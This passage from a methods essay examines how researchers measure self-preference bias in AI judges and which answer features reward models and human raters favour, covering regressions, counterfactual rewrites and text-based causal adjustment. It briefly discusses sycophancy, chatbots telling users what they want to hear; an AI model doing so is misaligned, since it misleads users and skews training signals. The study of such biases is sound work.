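A second rater lets the analyst correct for noise in the ratings. The correlation between two independent ratings within each author group estimates r, here 0.5. Dividing the coefficient on H by r gives the true slope of 1. Subtracting this slope times the average rating gap from the judge's average score gap then gives 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the judge and the raters use the same scale, the analyst can skip the regression and compare the two average gaps directly, since the noise averages out.

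Researchers hold quality fixed in several ways, and their choice determines which effect they estimate.

| Design | How it holds quality fixed | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Human votes, or tests that an answer passes or fails | All effects of authorship at the same vote or test result |
| Matched answers | Another model's answer with the same result or a similar score | The same, compared with how the judge treats others' answers |
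| Other judges | Their scores for the same answers | How far the judge departs from the others on its own work |
| Author labels | Identical text under different labels | The effect of being told who wrote it |

### Human votes and verifiable answers

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.520, is GPT-4's bias score, the highest of the eight.

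Noise in the votes could produce a score of this size. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. GPT-4 then gets 820 votes, of which 810 are correct, and its rivals get 180, of which 90 are correct. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, which gives a bias score of 0.49. Noisy votes would also explain the slightly negative scores of three early open models, if those models' answers were usually worse.

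A single visitor's vote is a noisy measure of what people in general prefer, even if human preference is the right standard. Wataoka and colleagues could defend that standard by replying that a judge is supposed to replace human voters.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid this noise. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of stronger models' self-preference coincides with objectively better answers, but that some of it is harmful, mainly on questions that the judge itself answers badly.

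Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges that mark one criterion at a time as met or not met. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge marked them as met. They then divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. To identify failed criteria, they used objective keys from IFEval, which checks instructions such as "no commas" across 541 prompts, and LiveCodeBench, which runs 5,685 tests on solutions to 177 programming problems. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has no objective key, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

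| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |

The same judge can favour its own answers on one benchmark and not on another. GPT-5's ratio of 20 may be unreliable, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts and the ratio's denominator is therefore probably very small. Pass or fail is also a coarse measure of quality. A failed test shows that code is wrong but not how hard the mistake is to see, and a strong model's bugs may be subtle.

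A panel of five judges, only one of which was GPT-5, also passed GPT-5's failing code 4.18 times as often as unrelated models' failing code. This suggests that other judges find GPT-5's mistakes hard to spot too. Pombal and colleagues tried to allow for this by grouping answers by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 among the hardest answers, with an interval that included 1. Difficulty probably explains some of the excess, but is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's.

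A judge can also mark its own mistakes as correct because it misunderstands the question. If a model believes that the answer to a problem is 12, it will write 12 and then mark 12 as correct, whoever wrote it. Its own wrong answers therefore get higher scores than other equally wrong answers. This is a direct effect of authorship as defined here, but it doesn't require the judge to recognise its own work.

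### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for the mistakes judges make on hard questions. They start with a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement. Their estimate of self-preference is the first probability minus the second.

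The swap matters because earlier measures counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference. By that standard, a judge that guessed at random would show 50% self-preference. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for a wrong answer it didn't write 35% of the time, authorship accounts for at most 5 percentage points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to methods from four earlier papers, using 16 models and 9 datasets. On AlpacaEval questions, self-preference fell from 39.1% to 6.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 43.5% to 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B, and from 41.4% to −2.3 points for Qwen2.5 3B. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty and report that half of the experiments lose statistical significance. In the abstract, they appear to use 89.6% for the share belonging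 to results that stay significant. The individual reductions fit the introduction better, since many exceed 80%.

The remaining self-preference could still partly reflect differences in quality, because one wrong answer can be worse than another. It could also partly reflect the judge making the same mistake when scoring as it made when answering. In the example above, the judge would score another model's 11 lower than its own 12 even if authorship had no effect on its scores. Using another model's answer of 12 would be a stricter control. The estimate also applies only to questions that both models got wrong, much as Han's comparison applied only to items that both checkpoints answered.

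Different measures may explain why studies disagree about whether reasoning before a verdict helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence for this. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% at its default setting to 92%, but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. These results can all be correct. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of both its own failures and others', and reasoning lowers these rates to 8% and 5% respectively, it makes fewer harmful errors, but the ratio between the rates rises from 1 to 1.6.

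### Other judges as the reference

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers often use other judges' scores to measure quality. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process images write 54,000 captions, then had every model score every caption. They standardised the scores by judge to remove differences in strictness, and then by the model that wrote the caption to remove differences in average quality. All 12 judges rated their own captions higher than the other judges' scores would predict. The largest standardised value was 3.02. This value is relative to how much the judges disagree about a model's captions, so it shows that a judge stands out but not by how many points.

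Averaging over thousands of captions removes most of the random noise, but it can't remove a preference that the judges share. If every judge on a panel favours long answers, a judge that writes long answers will not look biased. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, acknowledge that their own method, which trains judges' ratings to agree with a consensus, has this limitation. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, they found that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

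Including the tested judge in the reference also hides some of its bias. When Pombal and colleagues removed the judge or its family from the HealthBench panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to between 1.26 and 1.30.

Another approach uses other judges' scores to find pairs of equally good answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The judge being tested then saw each pair in both orders. Its self-preference was the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that didn't include its own answers.

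The estimates ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were clearly positive for eight models, negative for nine and near zero for three. This conflicts with Koyama and colleagues, who found only positive results, but they tested different models on different tasks.

The matching has the same fault as the noisy human ratings. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.658. If that is treated as an ordinary correlation, the average of the two scores has a reliability of about 0.79, so about a fifth of the quality gap between two authors would remain after matching. More of the gap would remain if the scores are less reliable within each author's answers. For a model that writes better answers than its rivals, this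 error raises the measured self-preference, so it can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result unless that model's answers were worse than average.

The formula for Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for a judge's indecision but doesn't remove its general preferences in style, although they say it does both. The baseline is the rate at which the judge picks a designated answer whichever order the two answers appear in. Since either answer in a pair can be the designated one, this is on average half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would therefore still show self-preference, even if it liked everyone's bullet points equally.

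### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

An experimenter can avoid measuring quality by showing a judge the same text under different author labels. The quality is then identical by construction.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a selection task to remove traces of writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. In the labelled experiment, the prompt described a selection as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model.

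Across 4,800 evaluations, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and all ten judges gave higher scores under "own". Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, while GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.244, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.116, so it doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

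These experiments identify the effect of the label, not the effect of a judge recognising its own style. Most evaluations have no label, so a judge would have to infer authorship from the text to react to it. Suppose a judge takes 60% of its own answers and 40% of other models' answers to be its own. If it reacts to this inference as it does to a label, recognition raises the scores of its own answers by 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.09 points, relative to other models' answers. The assumption that it reacts the same way to both is again the manipulation exclusion restriction of Aklin and colleagues, which the experiments don't test.

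Pombal and colleagues tested recognition more directly by asking nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers when it claimed them and 0.72 when it didn't. However, a judge might be more likely to claim answers that it already considers good. Sorting answers by whether the judge claims them has the same weakness as sorting test runs by whether a model says it is being tested.

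The labelled experiment also found almost no effect of true authorship (0.02 points), but its design guarantees a result near zero. Chae and colleagues had paired selections that the judge scored similarly without labels. If a judge had inflated the scores of its own selections by a full point, they would have paired each one with a better selection from another model, and the two scores would still have been similar.

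Their unlabelled experiment is better evidence on this question. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each author's average quality, they estimated a self-preference of 0.181 points across ten judges. The estimate fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Such judges can distort the estimate because the adjustment assumes that all judges react equally to quality. A judge that gives every selection a 5 will seem to favour its own selections if other judges rate those poorly. The near-zero average doesn't show that each judge is fair, since there were large differences between judges when the statistical model allowed self-preference to vary.

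### Perplexity as a bias or a mechanism

Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour their own answers because they favour predictable text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If a model gave every word in a text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity on that text would be 4, and higher probabilities would give a lower perplexity. Models usually have low perplexity on text they wrote themselves.

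Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often the judge chose each answer. For four of six models, the judge's choices depended more strongly on perplexity than human votes did. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. They conclude that the bias is essentially a response to perplexity.

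Controlling for perplexity can remove a bias or describe its mechanism, depending on the question. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any answer it finds predictable (low perplexity), and this applies to 80% of its own answers and 20% of other models' answers. If all the answers are equally good, its own get 0.4 extra points on average and the others get 0.1, so its own score 0.3 points higher. The difference is zero among equally predictable answers.

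The zero is the right result if the question is whether the judge reacts to authorship itself. Answering that question means holding predictability fixed, because the judge would give the same bonus to an equally predictable answer from another author. The 0.3 would then be a general bias towards predictable text that looks like self-preference.

On the other reading, the judge's answers are predictable to it because it wrote them, so perplexity mediates the effect of authorship on the score. The 0.3-point gap is then real self-preference, and the zero gap at equal perplexity shows only that the preference arises through perplexity. This reading suits anyone who uses the judge to rank models, because the judge's own model will still score 0.3 points too high on the leaderboard. Reporting only the gap at equal perplexity would hide that error.

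The evidence that self-preference works through perplexity is incomplete on either reading. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias score. Judges may also seem to depend more on perplexity than people do because human votes are noisier, which pulls win rates towards 50%. Predictable answers may be clearer or more often correct, in which case controlling for perplexity also removes some real differences in quality. A more direct test would be to rewrite answers to change their predictability, if this could be done without changing anything else.

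Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity. Their ratio in that quarter was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench. They had too few of the judges' own answers at higher perplexities for a reliable comparison. Even within the lowest quarter, a judge's own answers may be more predictable than the rest, so the 1.48 could partly reflect perplexity.

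Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as the cause of self-preference because judges did not, on average, prefer their own selections of story elements, even though each model had a recognisable pattern of choices. But every selection used sentences from the same list, which removed most of the differences in wording that perplexity measures. Their label effect does show that a judge can favour an answer because of its supposed author when the text is identical, which the answer's perplexity can't explain. Familiarity and author labels could both influence the same judge, and removing the labels would prevent only the label effect.

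## Finding out which features of an answer are rewarded

Authorship is one of many features that might raise an answer's score. Agreeing with the user, citing sources or writing at length might also raise it. Developers who train on ratings need to know which of these features raise the ratings. One approach is to record many features of each answer and regress people's preferences on all of them at once. Another is to change a single feature of an answer and score it again.

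### Regressing preferences on many features

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues applied the regression approach to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They used the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's published collection of human choices between two answers. They described each pair by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the choice from all 23. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. They concluded that the data favour answers that match the user's beliefs "all else equal", where "all else" means the other features in the regression.

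The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. This is good evidence about what a reward model could learn from the choices, but weaker evidence about what people like. When a user is right, a correct answer has to agree with the user, so people who care only about correctness can also seem to like agreement. The regression can separate the two preferences only if it includes an accurate measure of correctness.

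*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Across hh-rlhf and two other datasets, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery may reflect a preference for correct answers.

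Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, fitted a more elaborate regression to find out how citations relate to preferences between answers to scientific questions. Most of their data came from SciArena, where 102 researchers compared answers from 23 models. They dropped ties and pairs in which either answer had no citations, which left 12,249 comparisons. A second dataset, ResearchQA, supplied 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise. Four language models also judged every pair, in both orders. Unlike the human annotators, these models could not open the cited sources.

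The main features were the number of citations and their diversity. Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the citations, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source. Hou and colleagues added the average age of the sources for SciArena, and for ResearchQA the number of mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. They also controlled for length in characters and for unique content, a measure of how much of one answer's meaning the other doesn't cover. Each feature enters as the difference between answers A and B, in standard deviations:

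log-odds that A wins = β₁ × diversity + β₂ × number + … + group terms

The group terms let the baseline and some of the slopes vary between models, subjects and types of question, which makes this a mixed-effects model. The SciArena analysis includes a term for the model that wrote each answer, so citations don't look good just because a strong model cites a lot.

The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The four AI judges' figures are for SciArena.

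| Feature | People, SciArena | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork-Critic | People, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched citations | | | | | | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 | +21.4 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 | −0.2 |

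In both datasets, people tended to choose answers with fewer but more diverse citations. The intervals for citation diversity in SciArena (0.1 to 3.5) and citation count in ResearchQA (−12.9 to −0.1) only just exclude zero. Source age had no clear association with people's or the judges' preferences. Skywork-Critic was the only one of the four judges trained as a reward model, and the only one with no preference for length.

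Hou and colleagues write that their results are correlations and that they don't claim any feature causally affects preferences. The regression therefore can't establish that deleting citations would make answers more popular. Hou and colleagues add that an AI judge can learn to rely on a feature even if it isn't causal.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often present a regression's coefficients together in their second table, and readers tend to treat each one as the effect of its variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* credits Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland with popularising the name "Table 2 fallacy" for this mistake in 2013. The coefficients share a single set of adjustments, but the right adjustments differ between variables because a confounder for one cause may be a mediator for another.

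Citations show how this happens. Suppose that C, the number of citations, doesn't share a cause with any other feature or with the preference. Each citation brings a unit of content, K, because the answer reports what the source found. Citations and content both add length, L. Readers like content and length but find citation markers distracting. Leaving out random noise, the rules are

K = C

L = C + K

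Y = −2C + K + L

where Y is the strength of preference. With independent noise in K and L, regressing Y on all three features gives the last rule's coefficients: −2, 1 and 1. The total effect of one more citation is different. It costs 2 points as a distraction, but brings 1 through its content, 1 through the space the citation takes up and 1 through the space the content takes up, so preference rises by 1.

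| Feature | Coefficient with all three | Total effect | Regression that gives the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | −2 | +1 | Citations alone |
| Content | 1 | 2 | Content and citations |
| Length | 1 | 1 | All three |

The −2 is the controlled direct effect of a citation with content and length fixed, while the 1 for length is a total effect. A developer who removed citations because of the −2 would lose 1 point per citation if the content they added were also removed. *Reflection on modern methods* states that estimating the effect of a different cause usually requires a different model. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* advises against interpreting a confounder's coefficient at all, because the regression also holds fixed something the confounder affects. This advice applies to citations here because they are a confounder for content and length.

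Content could also cause citations, if a model decides what to claim and then looks for sources to attach. The content coefficient would then omit the part of content's effect that comes through citations. A language model writes claims and citations in the same pass, so a dataset of finished answers can't show which came first. Hou and colleagues checked that their features weren't too strongly correlated to separate, but that check addresses how precisely a regression can estimate its coefficients, not whether they represent causal effects.

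If the citation regression left out length and content, the citation coefficients would include the gains that citing sources produces by changing them. But the coefficients would also include the effects of content that accompanies citations for other reasons, such as a model knowing more about the topic. An experimenter could avoid this by randomly telling the same model to cite many or few sources and letting the rest of the answer change. The difference in win rates would be the total effect of the instruction.

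The coefficients on the number of citations and their diversity have to be read together. An answer that cites four sources once each has four citations and a diversity of 2 bits. Citing each source twice doubles the number but leaves diversity at 2 bits, while citing eight sources once each raises diversity to 3 bits. The negative coefficient on number applies to answers of equal diversity, where extra citations are often repeats, so it doesn't show that readers dislike extra sources.

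Adding new sources to an answer usually raises both features. Based on the coefficients, raising both by one standard deviation would lower the win rate by about 1.7 points in SciArena (1.8 − 3.5) and raise it by about 5.2 points in ResearchQA (11.7 − 6.5). These sums are rough because effects on win rates don't add exactly, but they show that whether a well-sourced answer gains or loses may depend on the dataset.

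*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes a related mistake in studies that include several measures of social position in the same regression. If researchers read each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to that measure, they implicitly assume that what the measures share has no effect. Diversity, number and content may likewise all reflect how well researched an answer is, so each could have a small coefficient even if good research has a large effect.

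The ResearchQA regression also doesn't adjust for which model wrote each answer, although every pair compares GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one model usually writes longer answers and people prefer it for its accuracy, the length coefficient will partly reflect accuracy. This might partly explain why the length coefficient is +21.4 in ResearchQA but −1.2 in SciArena, where the regression does adjust for the model. Hou and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences in annotators, data collection and the answers compared.

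### Changing one attribute at a time

Hou and colleagues also altered the reference list of one answer in some ResearchQA pairs, left the text and its numbered citations unchanged, and had the AI judges compare each pair again. Replacing publication years with future or wrong past years, or shuffling the words within titles, reduced the judges' preference for the altered answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping web addresses between references reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. Because nothing else in the pair had changed, these edits caused the drops in preference.

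Every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, although a future date is obviously impossible. The judges reacted to the references, but the experiment doesn't show how far they were assessing the references' validity. Their reaction to changed years is compatible with the negligible coefficients for source age in SciArena, because the regression covers only the variation in the data. About 80% of the citations there are from after 2019, and a randomly chosen past year can fall well outside that range.

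A program can change a date exactly, and experimenters can put a different author label on identical text, but changing an answer's tone or helpfulness requires rewriting it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much an attribute, such as positive sentiment, changes a reward model's score. It uses a language model to rewrite answers and cancels some of the side effects of rewriting.

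The obvious estimate of an attribute's effect on the score is the average score of answers with the attribute minus the average score of answers without it. Reber and colleagues call this estimate naive because the two groups can differ in other ways. For example, if negative reviews also contain more typos, the estimate mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos.

RATE works as follows:

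1. Label each answer y in a dataset by whether it has the attribute (w = 1) or not (w = 0).
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the answer so that the attribute flips and nothing else changes.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the attribute flips back.
4. Score the two rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
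5. Average the differences over all answers.

If R is the score and Re(y, w) is the rewrite of y with the attribute set to w, the difference for an answer that began with the attribute is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for one that began without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Reber and colleagues also average the two groups separately, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may change the score by a different amount than making an unhelpful one helpful.

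The original answer doesn't appear in either formula because comparing it with its first rewrite would also count everything else the rewriter tidied up. One film review in their data starts with a vowel, is full of typos, and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again but still has no typos, and it also scores −5.6, so RATE correctly estimates an effect of zero.

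The same thing happens with length. One short answer about the history of shooter games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite gave 0.147. The estimated gain from length is 0.038 with a single rewrite but only 0.007 with RATE, so most of the apparent gain came from changes that remained after the second rewrite.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes have the same result on average whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and in both the first and second rewrites. A rewriter can correct typos every time without violating this assumption, but not only when it makes a text more positive. The second assumption is that the rewards for the attribute and for the unintended changes add together.

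If the second assumption fails, RATE estimates the effect only for clean text. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1 point to the reward in clean text and 0.4 in text with typos, and half the original answers have typos. The average effect in the original data is 0.7, but RATE's estimate is 1 because the rewriter removes the typos.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they knew roughly what the true effect should be. They added typos to a growing share of the words in film reviews that start with a vowel. The naive estimate and the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the typos increased, while RATE stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They resampled the reviews so that the share of positive ones that were long rose from 50% to 100%, with the opposite change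 among negative ones. RATE again stayed near zero, the single-rewrite estimate fell slightly below zero, and the naive estimate changed with the artificial correlation.

For several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, its improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed.

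The suggestion about length bias depends on what "longer" means. The rewriter was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so it could do little except use more words to make the same points. A small effect therefore shows that this kind of lengthening did little to raise the reward models' scores. The models might still give higher scores to the long answers that chatbots naturally write, and a developer training against the reward model would need to know that too.

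The instruction determines whether a rewrite measures a direct or a total effect. In the worked example about citations, adding citations while holding everything else fixed would lower preference by 2 points each, but asking the model to support the answer with sources, and letting it report what those sources found, would raise preference by 1. RATE's instruction to change nothing else is meant to measure the direct effect.

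### When a rewrite changes more than the attribute

The double rewrite can't cancel a side effect that the first rewrite introduces and the second reverses. In one published example, an answer lists what a criminal justice degree is able to provide, and GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version also fails to answer the question, and the reward model may have penalised that.

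Length is a common side effect of this kind, because a request for a more helpful answer often produces a longer one. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for helpfulness and 0.2 points for every 100 words. If the helpful and unhelpful rewrites both have 200 words, each gets 0.4 points for length and their scores differ by 0.5. If the helpful rewrite has 300 words instead, the difference is 0.7.

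The estimate of 0.7 is correct as a total effect if being more helpful requires those extra words, but it overstates the direct effect, which RATE is meant to measure. Reporting the lengths of both rewrites would at least show readers that the problem exists.

When rewriting an answer to change its helpfulness also changes its length, it is better to request four versions of each answer, helpful and unhelpful at 200 and at 300 words, and compare them by requested length than to keep only the pairs of equal length. Keeping only those pairs conditions on an intermediate feature, because the rewrite affects length, and it selects the questions on which helpfulness takes few words. Comparing the four versions gives the direct effect of helpfulness at each length and shows whether helpfulness matters more in short answers than in long ones. Developers can also use rewritten pairs to train a reward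 model, but the model will then also learn from any unintended difference within a pair.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true counterfactual to check a rewrite against, so they judged the quality of the rewrites by reading them. Some attributes can't be flipped sensibly. For example, when GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it rewrote the question to ask whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

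### Adjusting for the rest of the text

It would be simpler to leave the answers as they are and adjust for everything in the text except the attribute. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define the quantity this would estimate. The natural effect of an attribute includes the other language that usually comes with it. For example, funny film scripts also tend to be more optimistic, so humour's natural effect on an audience includes some of the effect of optimism. The isolated effect is the difference the attribute makes when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it:

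isolated effect = E[Y(1, rest) − Y(0, rest)]

Lin and colleagues estimate an attribute's effect on the outcome by weighting each text by the inverse of the probability of its attribute value, given the rest of its language. They combine this with a model that predicts the outcome from the text, so the estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

The weights require overlap, so texts with the same remaining language must occur both with and without the attribute. Suppose 100 answers share a description and 99 of them contain a citation. The one without a citation gets a weight of 100, and the estimate for that description depends on how people happened to rate that answer. If all 100 contain a citation, there are no answers without one to compare them with.

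This always happens when the description is the whole text. If two answers match word for word, either both contain a citation or neither does, so holding the full text fixed leaves no variation in the attribute. A shorter description restores overlap but leaves out other features that may affect the rating. The citation study used a very short description, controlling only for length and unique content. In the GPT-2 simulation described earlier, the full documents also predicted the treatment almost perfectly, and adjusting for them made the estimate worse.

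Lin and colleagues call this the fidelity–overlap trade-off and measure both. In a test with Amazon reviews, they generated the outcome from ten word categories, so they knew each category's true effect. As they adjusted for more of the other nine categories, the estimate of one category's effect moved closer to the truth, even though overlap got worse. The outcome depended only on these ten categories, so a complete description was possible in this test.

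A more realistic test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Almost every way of describing the posts gave an estimate with the right sign, but every 95% interval included both the trial's result and zero. Overlap was worst for one of the embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers moved their estimates into the trial's confidence interval, but their own intervals were so wide that this only weakly suggests shorter descriptions help.

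Lin and colleagues think the overlap assumption is reasonable in practice because no description captures a whole text. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, they argue that a good enough embedding predicts the attribute perfectly. They steered language models to generate more than 600,000 texts expressing a chosen feature with varying strength, then compared the texts where it was strongest with those where it was weakest. Ordinary embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to.

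Feldman and colleagues address this by removing information about the attribute from the embedding before they adjust for it. In the main version, they predict each number in the embedding from the attribute and subtract the prediction. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, adjusting for what remained gave much less bias than adjusting for the full embedding. However, they generated the simulated outcomes from these reduced embeddings, which assumes that the subtraction removed nothing important.

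The subtraction can remove what an analyst needs to adjust for. Suppose T is 1 for funny texts and 0 for others, optimism is Z = T + e, where e is independent noise, and the rating is Y = T + 2Z. The isolated effect of humour is then 1. Subtracting the part of Z that T predicts leaves only e. Since Y = 3T + 2e, adjusting for e gives an effect of 3, the same as making no adjustment.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2Lδ, where L is how strongly the outcome responds to the rest of the text and δ is how much the rest differs between the groups after the adjustment. In the humour example, L is 2 and δ is 1, so the bound is 4 and the actual error is 2. The bound is small only if the steering changed little besides the intended feature or the adjustment still captures what else the steering changed. Measuring optimism directly and adjusting for it would give the correct effect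 of 1, if the data include both funny and unfunny texts at the same level of optimism.

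## Reward models trained to ignore length

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers may want to train another whose score stays the same when only the length of an answer changes.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this aim for any model that makes predictions from text. Let Z be a feature that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

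f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same result for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". For a reward model that should ignore length, f is the score and Z is the length.

Checking this condition requires new versions of each answer that differ only in length, and these are hard to write. Developers therefore usually enforce only statistical independence between the score and the feature, a weaker condition that they can check in ordinary data. For length, this means that answers of every length have the same distribution of scores.

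### Independence overall or given the label

An invariant predictor may be independent of Z across all the data or only among cases with the same label. Veitch and colleagues show that which of these holds depends on how the data was generated.

In one example, people vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the predictor should ignore the review's sentiment. The text affects the votes. Suppose books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers also click "helpful" more often. Product type then confounds sentiment and votes. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect. Those parts are connected to sentiment only through the votes, which are a collider, so the predictions are independent of sentiment across all reviews. Comparing only reviews with the same votes would create an association between the predictions and sentiment.

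In another example, a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review explaining it, and a model predicting the rating from the text should ignore the film's genre. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, accurate predictions must also be higher on average for romantic comedies. An invariant model's predictions are then independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating.

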